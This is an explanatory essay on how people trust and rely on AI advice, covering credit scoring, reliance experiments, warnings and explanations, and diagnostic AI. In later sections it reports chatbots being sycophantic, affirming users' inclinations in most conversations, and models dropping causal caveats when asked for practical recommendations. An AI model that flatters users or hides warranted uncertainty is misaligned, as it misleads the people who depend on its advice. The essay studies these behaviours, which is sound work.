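# Strong AI and the society that depends on it: trust in computer advice, audits of machine decisions, and the law of algorithmic transparency

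## What trust in a computer has rested on, and what strong AI changes

Computers have helped make decisions about people for about half a century. Lenders were scoring applicants for consumer credit automatically by the 1970s, and the demand that people should be able to see what goes into such scores is about as old. Similar systems now advise doctors, employers and public offices, who have to decide when to follow the advice. Everyone else needs a way to hold the organisations behind it to account when it is wrong. Both tasks get harder as the systems improve, because the people who take the advice become less able to check it.

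### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, is a property of whoever receives the trust, and people can trust the untrustworthy or fail to trust those who deserve it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, uses the researchers Lee and See's definition of trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can observe it directly by recording whether someone accepts a machine's advice, but they have to ask people about their trust, usually with a questionnaire.

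People can rely on a computer's advice without trusting it. A loan officer may distrust the score on her screen but follow it because her employer requires it. Even a perfect record of what she did would not show whether she was right to do it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure this, and separates overreliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Appropriate reliance means doing neither, which requires some ability to tell right advice from wrong. How often a person agrees with the system is a poor measure of that ability. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and the loan officer accepts everything, she makes the right decision 95 times but overrelies in all five cases where her judgment could have helped.

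People can also trust a system for the wrong reason. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. They propose testing this by making the system worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. If a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look professional, she will still trust it when its accuracy collapses, so her trust was unwarranted even while the tool worked. They add that people trust a system to do something in particular, such as predict defaults correctly or avoid discriminating by race, and a system may deserve trust for one of these and not for another.

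Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine. Most of them define trust as reliance plus some extra factor, and a common test for that factor is whether betrayal is possible. A broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but does not betray him. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the harsher suspicion that talk of "trustworthy AI" is a marketing ploy. The dispute matters less than it might seem, because a bank's reliance on a bad score harms a wrongly refused borrower whether or not that reliance counts as trust.

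### Trusting a person, a device and an institution

People rely on an alarm clock because clocks of that kind have worked, and they trust a friend because of what they believe about the friend's intentions. Most dealings in a large society fall between these cases. In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which concerns someone's character and motives, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably. A friend asked to carry a parcel across town and a post office paid to do it may both deliver, but only the postal arrangement can grow into a worldwide service, and it relies on laws and technology rather than affection or shared history.

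Borrowing money has shifted from trust in a person to trust in a system. A customer once needed a relationship with a banker. Now a scoring system determines who gets a loan, and more people can borrow from more lenders. The drawback, according to Schneier, is that a system working at that scale has to follow rules and ignore most of the context, and the rules introduce bias.

Schneier worries that people will mistake one kind of trust for the other when they use AI. A chatbot converses like a person, so its users will tend to treat it as a friend, although it is a service that a company runs for its own purposes. If it recommends a hotel, the user cannot tell whether the hotel was the best choice or had paid the company a commission. This is a forecast, which Schneier bases on how internet companies already behave rather than on measurements. If trust in AI is really trust in the organisations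 that control it, he argues, then the law should bind those organisations.

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Members of the public are rarely in the position of the user in most research on trust in AI, who assesses a particular system and then chooses whether to use it. They often do not know that a system has assessed them, they lack the expertise to judge it, and they cannot opt out. They can, however, trust or distrust the whole arrangement of rules, inspectors and penalties around AI, much as a patient trusts an unfamiliar doctor because medicine has ways of removing bad ones. On this account, the public needs to know that someone competent has examined the system and can punish failures, and needs to see that power used now and then. Knowles and Richards expect public explanations of how a system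 works to erode trust, by suggesting that citizens have to do the checking themselves.

The argument is theoretical, and the idea of warranted trust exposes a gap in it. An inspector's certificate can reassure people just as a handsome screen does. That reassurance is warranted only if the inspector would refuse to certify a worse system, so an institution that vouches for computers needs its own grounds for doing so.

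### One loan, decided two ways

Until recently, those grounds came largely from how people made software. A person writes the rules that a conventional program follows. For a learned model, engineers instead write a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit past data. Those numbers then determine what the model does.

Anyone with a copy of a credit scorecard can see why it led a bank to refuse a loan. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) prints such a scorecard, a table that a programmer could turn into a few dozen lines of code. Every applicant starts with 385 points. A woman with an outside risk rating of 75 gains 5 points. She gains 8 more because her accounts are 90 months old on average, and another 5 because she has never fallen behind on 97% of them. But she loses 13 because she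 has drawn 65% of her available revolving credit. These four lines bring her to 390 (the card has several more). If the bank requires 400 points, a cut-off invented for this example, it turns her down. Had she drawn less than 26% of her credit, she would have gained 8 points instead of losing 13, and her total of 411 would have got her the loan.

Statisticians normally fit the scorecard's points to the records of past borrowers, so it is only partly a written program. But it is small enough for a clerk to apply with a pencil, and the bank can adopt it, line by line, as its policy.

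*Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes a learned model from the digital bank Nubank. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it predicts from customers' transactions who will default. It improved on the bank's earlier method by 1.25% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks bad risks above good ones, which is a large gain for the field, and Nubank deployed such models across more than 100 million users. In *PRAGMA* (2026), Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues at Revolut, another digital bank, trained models with between 10 million and 1 billion adjustable numbers on banking records, for tasks including credit scoring and fraud detection. Nobody could read such a model as the bank's policy, because the applicant's refusal comes out of millions of multiplications, and no single one of them is the rule about revolving credit.

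Engineers accepted this loss to escape the limits of hand-written rules. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) recounts how the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s used such rules for tasks like medical diagnosis. Extracting the rules from experts could take years, and the systems became brittle as they grew. Learning from data avoided that obstacle, but people could no longer easily say what the machine had learned. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. He says this opacity legally prevents the use of such models in mortgage lending, where lenders must explain their decisions. Nubank's deployment suggests that the legal restrictions are looser for some kinds of lending,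 or in some countries, than in others.

### Which of the old grounds survive

One reason to trust a program is that it has a specification, a statement of what it should do, so that any output is either right or wrong. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, use the example of tax software. Nobody would accept a program that computed the correct tax for only 98% of households, because even one wrong return is a bug. A learned model has no such specification, and engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot write one. No document specifies which applicants should get a loan in the way that a tax code specifies what they owe. The bank can only measure how often the model's predictions came true, and this average does not settle individual cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) shows on real data that several models can be almost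 equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people, so an applicant refused by one model might have got her loan from another that is about as accurate.

The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because most ordinary software has only informal, partial specifications, or none on paper, as Kästner and colleagues concede. They argue that engineers could in principle write one when needed and use it to settle a disagreement.

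**Repeatable output.** People expect a computer to give the same answer to the same question. The scorecard does, and a learned model that outputs a single score normally does too, until the bank retrains it. But language models usually pick each word partly by chance. Operators can turn the chance off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, and even then the answers vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They varied because a server handles many customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its chips add up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the word the model picks. The advice one customer receives can therefore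 depend on how many requests from other customers the server is handling.

This can affect verdicts as well as wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often language models grading answers reversed their verdicts between identical runs. At temperature zero the rate was 2.8% for one older model and 7.9% for another. A repeatable answer can still be wrong, but of the three grounds for trust, repeatability is the one engineers can most nearly restore. Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition stayed fixed, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test, the change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

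With ordinary software, the AI researcher Josh Batson told Lawfare, an engineer can step through the code and find the line that caused an error. If a bank's scorecard subtracts 13 points instead of 3, someone can correct that entry and leave every other line alone. Errors in systems with learned components can be harder to pin on one part. Kästner and colleagues describe a system of three models that captioned a photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though the picture contained no blender. The object detector had reported one with low confidence, the model that writes sentences had produced an implausible phrase, and the model that ranks the sentences had picked it anyway, so all three contributed to the error. When researchers corrected the object detector's output by hand for another photograph, the final caption got worse. Ordinary software can also surprise its makers when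 two components that each work alone interfere with each other, but engineers can usually reconstruct what happened.

### What strong AI adds

All of this applies to a model that does nothing except score loans. In that case one further safeguard remains, which is that an experienced loan officer may know more about lending than the model does and may notice when a score looks absurd. Strong AI weakens that safeguard. The term here means AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual work. (The philosopher John Searle used the same words in 1980 for a different claim, that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. A system could be strong in the sense used here whether or not Searle's claim is true.)

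In December 2026 the best systems come close to that description in some fields and fall short of it in others. They have proved mathematical theorems that specialists had tried and failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI, for purposes ranging from homework to medical questions, and many of them ask about subjects they don't know well enough to judge the answer.

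A person who knows less than her adviser can still have good reasons to listen. Jacovi and colleagues use the example of a doctor to distinguish two sources of warranted trust. A doctor can earn a patient's trust by citing respectable studies for what she proposes, so that the patient can follow her reasoning, or by building a long record of correct diagnoses. The two main proposals for holding AI to account correspond roughly to these two sources.

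Algorithmic openness is the disclosure of a system's code, data, model or logic to the public, to regulators or to the people it affects. It helps only if readers can understand what is disclosed and have some idea of what sound reasoning in that field looks like, which is hard when the model contains a billion numbers. In a functional audit, the auditor feeds the system inputs, records the outputs and compares them with a stated standard, for example that equally creditworthy men and women should get loans at the same rate. This does not depend on examining the inside of the system. The results are good evidence about future decisions to the extent that the test cases resemble later applicants.

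Society can leave either kind of work to specialists, as Knowles and Richards would want, and neither kind normally includes rechecking every decision. A bank with 100 million customers cannot pay someone to rework each score by hand. With strong AI, a person might be unable to rework the scores even if the bank could pay for it. How can a society rely on advice that it cannot check case by case?

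## How people decide whether to follow a computer's advice

A loan officer cannot redo a learned model's calculation, but she still has to decide, for each applicant, whether to follow the score on her screen. Psychologists have studied decisions like hers for decades, mostly arguing about whether people listen to computers too much or too little. If human judgment is supposed to catch a machine's mistakes, it matters more whether people follow the advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

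### Measuring reliance

An experimenter who knows the correct answers can sort every decision into one of four cells. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 real listings from a German website, with photographs and technical details, alongside a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts determined the right answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them, and they did not tell participants how they were doing. The table shows how the 3,840 decisions divided.

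| | Followed the advice | Rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (75.0%) | 54.2% (appropriate) | 20.8% (under-reliance) |
| Advice wrong (25.0%) | 15.3% (overreliance) | 9.7% (appropriate) |

Participants overrode the model in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected a correct answer. Their final decisions were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted every verdict.

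The rows of the table are more informative than the total. Participants followed right advice 72% of the time and wrong advice 61% of the time. The gap of 11 points is a rough measure of discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. A person who accepts all advice or decides by tossing a coin has a gap of zero, while someone who followed all the right advice and none of the wrong would have a gap of 100. If a new screen design raises both rates equally, the gap stays the same, but accuracy still improves because the model is usually right. An experiment that reports only accuracy can therefore make greater deference look like better judgment.

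The table cannot show how far the advice influenced anyone. These participants saw the verdict together with the car, so a person who would have called the price fair anyway counts as having followed the model. To isolate the influence, researchers ask for a judgment before the advice and another one after it. When the judgments are numbers, they calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

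In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) showed people a photograph of a man and asked them to guess his weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Suppose a participant first guesses 143 pounds and then changes her answer to 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her first guess and the advice, so her weight of advice is 9/20, or 0.45. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it completely would give 1.

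A weight of 0.45 shows how far she moved, but not whether she should have moved further. When the adviser is one randomly chosen stranger, earlier research puts the best weight at about 0.5, because averaging two people's guesses cancels out some of their errors. People typically give the advice a weight of 0.30 to 0.35. The formula also becomes unstable when the first guess is close to the advice, because the denominator is then near zero and a trivial change of mind produces a huge ratio. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) deals with this in one analysis by dropping every round in which the first guess and the advice were less than five units apart.

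### Complacency, aversion and appreciation

Studies of how people respond to computer advice appear to contradict each other. Some, on pilots, medical staff and military operators, found that people stop checking the advice. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed these studies in 2010. As Okumura (2026) recounts in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, they distinguished complacency, a general tendency to lean on automated advice, from automation bias, the tendency to adopt the advice without verifying it independently. They traced both to how people divide their attention. People skip the check more often when their workload is heavier. For example, a nurse with several patients in trouble will attend to them rather than check a dosing system that has been right all month.

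Forecasting researchers worried instead that people trusted algorithms too little. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than human experts did. Experts who heard about such results tended not to believe them. Some businesses were still reluctant decades later. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms to forecast, although the firms that did made fewer errors.

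*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that watching a statistical model make forecasts made people less likely to rely on it, even though it forecast much better than they did. In the first of the paper's five studies, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had turned out. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one. Others only made their own forecasts, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next 10 students. In the studies that used this task, the model's predictions correlated with the results at 0.53, against 0.16 for the humans (1 would be perfect).

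The same thing happened in all four studies that varied what participants saw, including two with a different task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who watched both forecasters saw the model forecast better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but did not lose confidence in themselves after seeing their own larger errors.

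Logg and her co-authors then found that people favoured advice from algorithms. Participants who believed that the 163 pounds came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who believed it came from other participants. In the worked example, a weight of 0.30 would have moved the guesser only to 149 pounds. The preference held for predictions of where songwould land in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and even for guesses about whether one person would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). When the team asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, they predicted the reverse on average.

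Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the experiments compared. Logg and colleagues note that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than they chose themselves. Others turned against it after seeing it make mistakes, and nobody in the photograph experiment saw the algorithm make one. The preference for algorithms also shrank when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. People discount almost everyone's advice, so a choice between a model and oneself measures self-confidence as well as distrust of models. National security professionals also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. But self-confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues found the same reaction to errors when participants chose between the model and a stranger.

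Automation bias concerns whether a busy person checks the computer's advice. An official might sincerely say that she prefers her own judgment to the computer's, yet still approve forty recommendations in a morning without opening the files.

It is less clear whether people still prefer algorithms when the alternative is a human expert. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* measured how much weight 69 people gave to advice from a company's AI, a personal AI and a human expert. The three averages were within 0.06 of one another, and no difference was statistically significant. The sample is small, but the contrast with the photograph experiment makes sense because the human advisers there were only other participants.

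### When nobody sees the error

If people rely less on a machine after seeing it make mistakes, they should keep relying on it when they can't see its mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants took advice from a language model and learned the right answer after every question. Within a few rounds they had adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy. So people can learn when to follow a machine's advice if they get prompt, unambiguous feedback.

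People seldom get feedback on a computer's advice. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on a pension or a career may wait years to find out whether it was good, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Without feedback, people have to judge the advice by its content and manner. The same experiment gives little reason to think they can do this well. It found no "truth advantage", which suggests that participants did not notice any differences in how the model argued when it was wrong.

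Experiments on harder decisions have had similar results. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one version of the AI told participants which treatment plans to avoid. When it wrongly warned them against a good plan, the share who chose such a plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. This shift was not significantly different in size from the one good advice produced. The study used only six cases, three with good advice and three with poor, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it should have detected a clear ability to spot bad advice.

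People can also say they don't know, an option the four-cell table leaves out. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that in one study, access to AI advice reduced such answers by about 16 percentage points. It also reduced the share of correct answers by about 18 points, while people became more confident in their answers. Rewarding accuracy reduced the extra confidence but barely changed the other two effects, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the results, at least on its own.

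### Warnings and displayed uncertainty

Designers have tried to help people make better decisions about when to follow a computer's advice. A design change can widen the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, or it can raise or lower both rates together. Shifting both rates helps if people rely on the advice far too little or far too much, but it doesn't make them better at recognizing when a particular piece of advice is wrong.

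The easiest remedy is a notice that the system can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on people using AI for tasks such as choosing a product or making a diagnosis. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies reviewed, as one would expect from a message that is the same for right and wrong answers. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no detectable difference to how medical students took its diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before. Describing where a particular system tends to fail worked better, improving both error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains. Such a warning gives users some grounds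 for treating one answer differently from the next, though few studies have tested it.

Displayed uncertainty extends the idea to single answers. A system might highlight the phrases it has least confidence in, or attach a probability to each answer. For this to help people tell right advice from wrong, the system's confidence has to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers it marks as 80% certain are right. Mishra and colleagues cite several experiments, among the more encouraging in this literature, in which people did get better at telling right advice from wrong after seeing how likely each piece was to be correct. However, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that such displays are often poorly calibrated in practice. A model that gives wrong answers with high confidence will steer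 its users towards those errors, and a chatbot that hedges every answer gives them no more information than a general warning that it can make mistakes.

The used-car experiment tested an indirect signal of uncertainty. Half of the participants saw the model's overall verdict along with two others, one based on the photographs alone and one based on the specifications alone. Showing these two verdicts when they conflicted had practically no effect, although the researchers had expected the conflict to make people more cautious. When the two verdicts matched, showing them made people more likely to follow both right advice (80%, up from 71%) and wrong advice (75%, up from 62.5%).

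The model was right 75% of the time whether or not its partial verdicts matched, so agreement among them was no reason to trust it more. The verdicts all came from the same model and shared its blind spots, but participants treated agreement as a second opinion. The experiment cannot show how they would have used disagreement if it had predicted errors, as it may in other systems, or if someone had told them what it meant.

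### Explanations and clarifying questions

Explanation is the most studied remedy. The idea is that people who see a system's reasons can notice when those reasons are bad. In the used-car experiment, half of the participants received a short written rationale with each verdict, and they made the correct decision about 3 percentage points more often than the others.

Many AI assistants now ask a question or two before they answer, so that the answer will fit the user's circumstances. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined how these questions affect users. They gave 180 people everyday tasks with firm requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. Each participant received one sound plan and two plans that each broke one requirement, for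 example by proposing a lock with a two-week delivery time. In this study, following the advice meant accepting the plan unchanged.

| What the designers added | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 9.9 → 12.3 points |
| Clarifying questions (Zheng and colleagues) | 61% → 76% | 39% → 52% | 22 → 24 points |

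Neither change had much effect on the gap. In the used-car experiment, the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so people made more correct decisions because they agreed more often with a model that was usually right. If the model had been less accurate than its users, the same explanations might have lowered their accuracy.

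The clarifying questions had a larger effect, increasing acceptance of both sound and flawed plans. Part of the increase for sound plans was justified, because those plans now matched what the participants had asked for, but the increase for flawed plans was not. Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They were also worse at catching mistakes in the part of the plan that a question had covered, accepting 60% of the plans with an error there and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. The researchers suggest that answering questions makes people feel understood and therefore see less need to check. Ratings of general trust in the assistant did not change, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

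After the tasks, the researchers revealed each planted error and asked whether the participant had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed the specific problem had accepted the faulty paragraph only 24% of the time. Those who said they had suspected something, without knowing what, had accepted it 90% of the time, about as often as people who had noticed nothing. Participants may have overstated what they noticed. But if these recollections are roughly accurate, vague suspicion rarely makes people act, which helps explain why general warnings do so little.

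Material that lets users check an answer seems to help them decide whether to rely on it. Blanchard and colleagues found that explanations can raise reliance on correct and incorrect responses alike, while cited sources and noticeable inconsistencies go with less reliance on incorrect ones. If a chatbot tells a traveller that her ticket includes a 23-kilogram bag, a link to the airline's baggage page lets her confirm this in seconds, whereas a paragraph on how airlines set their allowances makes the answer feel complete without helping her check it. Detailed accounts of a model's reasoning can even distract users. Mishra and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people who saw how a model reached its prediction could be less likely to notice large errors, apparently because they were studying the model instead of the case. All of this assumes that the explanation describes the model's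 reasoning correctly, which is a separate problem.

### Abstention and forced thinking

A system can also withhold advice when it has nothing useful to offer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how people react when an AI adviser sometimes does this. Its 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions without learning the results. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and the AI gave none on two of the middle decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

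The reaction depended on how much people thought they knew. Among those who rated themselves most expert in finance, the selective adviser raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers think confident people find it tiring to keep reconciling someone else's recommendations with their own views, and that they get a rest when the AI sometimes gives no advice. When the AI advised every time, confident people's acceptance declined over the session even though it never gave bad advice, which suggests that visible errors aren't the only thing that puts people off.

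Every recommendation in the experiment was sound, and the computer withheld advice at random, so the results show how willing people were to take advice but cannot show whether they got better at rejecting bad advice. A real system that withholds advice when it is likely to be wrong would help in a different way, by removing some of the bad advice before a person has to judge it. How well this works depends on how closely the system's confidence matches its accuracy, as it does when a system displays its uncertainty.

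The last group of remedies, called cognitive forcing functions, makes users think before they can accept the advice. The interface might hide the AI's answer until they have entered their own, or impose a delay. According to Mishra and colleagues, these methods reduce overreliance but require more effort, and Liu and colleagues add that they risk under-reliance. People also tend to like them less. The weight-of-advice experiments, in which everyone commits to an estimate first, suggest that the under-reliance might arise because people tend to defend an answer they have already written down, against good advice as well as bad. In the photograph experiment, the advice of 163 pounds was really the average of 415 people's guesses and deserved a weight well above one half, but even participants who thought it came from an algorithm moved less than halfway toward it.

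Liu and colleagues studied what careful users do without being prompted. They planted false information in a chatbot's answers and recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people who used it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Participants who let few of the errors into their final work tended to read the task closely at the start and to edit whatever they pasted. Those who let many through skipped the reading, copied whole passages and kept going back to the chatbot. Some hesitated and asked it a follow-up question, but then accepted the false answer. These are correlations, and people who are good at a task may simply read it more carefully, so making everyone read the task first would not necessarily help the second group catch more errors.

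Prompts about the answer itself may be more promising. Zheng and colleagues cite work in which users got better at spotting a language model's flawed claims when they were asked questions designed to make them reason about those claims. The other remedies that improved this kind of discrimination also focus on the particular answer. Cited sources, a description of a system's weak points and a well-calibrated probability all give the user information that bears on whether that answer is right.

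### What conversation adds

Older forms of computer advice had no tone of voice and did not adapt to the reader. If a credit scorecard produces 390 points, it does so whoever reads it, even if the loan officer hopes for 400. A chatbot's advice is written in fluent prose, sounds equally confident about tax, medicine and car repair, and depends on what the user has said so far. Language models also tend to be sycophantic, telling people what they seem to want to hear.

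*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human advisers in live text chats. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of any winnings they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with a current version of ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The chatbot wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers. In 87% of conversations it affirmed what the user was inclined to do, compared with 47% for humans, and both almost never challenged the user outright.

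People rated the chatbot as more rational, more convincing and more trustworthy than the human advisers, by nearly a standard deviation on each scale, which is a large difference for this kind of research. They also noticed that it agreed with them more, but this did not seem to count against it. The more an adviser, human or chatbot, agreed with people, the less manipulative they judged it to be.

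Donations averaged £25.80 after a chat with the AI, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. Higher trust did not bring higher reliance, which is consistent with the distinction between the two. This does not show that chatbots cannot change behaviour, because the AI and human advisers recommended almost the same amount when they named one, about £36. The chatbot seems to have reached that figure by accommodating its users. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries. A donation also has no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether sycophancy makes people worse at rejecting bad advice. It does show that testing a model in isolation may not reveal what it will recommend to a person who has their own views.

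People can also think well of an AI tool when its results are poor. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, people who chose cars using an AI search tool reported a more satisfying experience than people who used ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. Using a capable model does not guarantee good decisions either. In another experiment, members of the public worked through medical scenarios with leading language models. They identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used whatever resources they normally would.

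Advice given in conversation can also lack the caveats that a careful reader would look for. Okumura gave four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, business data that showed a correlation but did not establish its cause. For instance, a manager might learn that the departments that use AI tools sell more. The tools may be responsible, or the successful departments may have been the first to buy them. When the request was framed as an academic question, the models declined to infer a cause in at least 91.7% of trials. When the same data came with a request for practical advice, they declined in 6.7% to 18.3% of trials. When the practical request asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, 1 response in 200 kept this caution.

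The models could still give the caution. When asked in one sentence to reconsider the judgment in terms of cause and effect, they included it again in 71% to 100% of responses. But a manager who asks for a plan will seldom think to add that request unless she already suspects what is wrong with the plan.

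## Human checking and human skill when the machine is usually right

A common safeguard against bad machine advice is to have a person review it. A loan officer, for example, looks at the machine's score, considers the applicant and overrules the machine when she disagrees. Overruling it may correct a mistake, but it may also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and that risk grows as the machine gets more accurate.

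### When an override helps

Suppose the machine is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer rejects a share *d* of its wrong answers and, by mistake, a share *f* of its right ones. Assume for now that every question has two possible answers, so that each override turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. The final answer is right if the machine was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the machine was wrong and she caught it:

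accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Without review, accuracy is *a*. The difference between the two is (1 − a)d − af, which is the errors she removes minus the errors she adds. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

d/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is right, and it climbs steeply.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | d/f must exceed | If she catches half the errors, she must reject fewer than |
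|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 4 | 12.5% of right answers |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 2.6% of right answers |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 0.5% of right answers |

When a machine decides 1,000 cases with 99% accuracy, a reviewer who catches 5 of its 10 errors does net harm if she also overturns more than 5 of its 990 right answers.

People can fall far short of even a low threshold. In the used-car experiment, where the model was right 75% of the time, participants needed a ratio above 3 but reached only 1.4.

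Real decisions differ from this model. Many have more than two possible answers. A doctor who correctly rejects a diagnosis of pneumonia still has to work out what the patient does have, and if she manages this only half the time, the required ratio doubles. Some errors also do more harm than others. If catching a wrong answer does ten times as much good as rejecting a right one does harm, the required ratio falls to a tenth of its value in the table.

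The machine's accuracy also varies between kinds of cases. A credit model that is right 95% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time about applicants who recently arrived from abroad. The required ratio for them is 1.5, and a loan officer who knows about this weakness can do a lot of good by reviewing those applications and leaving the rest alone. This may partly explain why warnings that describe where a system fails work better than general ones.

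### How accurate the machines have become

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which software called an orchestrator simulates a panel of clinical experts. The orchestrator chooses questions about the patient's history, orders tests, revises its hypotheses as results arrive and then commits to a diagnosis. Much of the test material came from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) explains that the researchers converted each case into an encounter in which the doctor or the machine has to request the evidence piece by piece. Earlier tests of medical AI usually posed multiple-choice questions that already included the relevant facts.

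MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The thresholds for a helpful override are therefore about 5 for the hard cases and 4 for the emergency cases, without allowing for the difficulty of finding the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one. If a physician overruled the system every time her own diagnosis differed, the final accuracy on the hard cases would be her 36%. To improve on 83%, she would have to know which of her disagreements to act on.

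In the simulated cases, the system never had to examine a patient or take a history from someone frightened and forgetful. Every patient in the hard set had a disease unusual enough to publish, so those cases cannot show how often the system would suggest a rare disease in a person with a cold. The study compared the system with individual physicians, although a hospital would often refer such patients to specialists or a team. It also did not measure treatment or patients' health. The next step is a study with real patients, and The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will test the tool on triage in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital.

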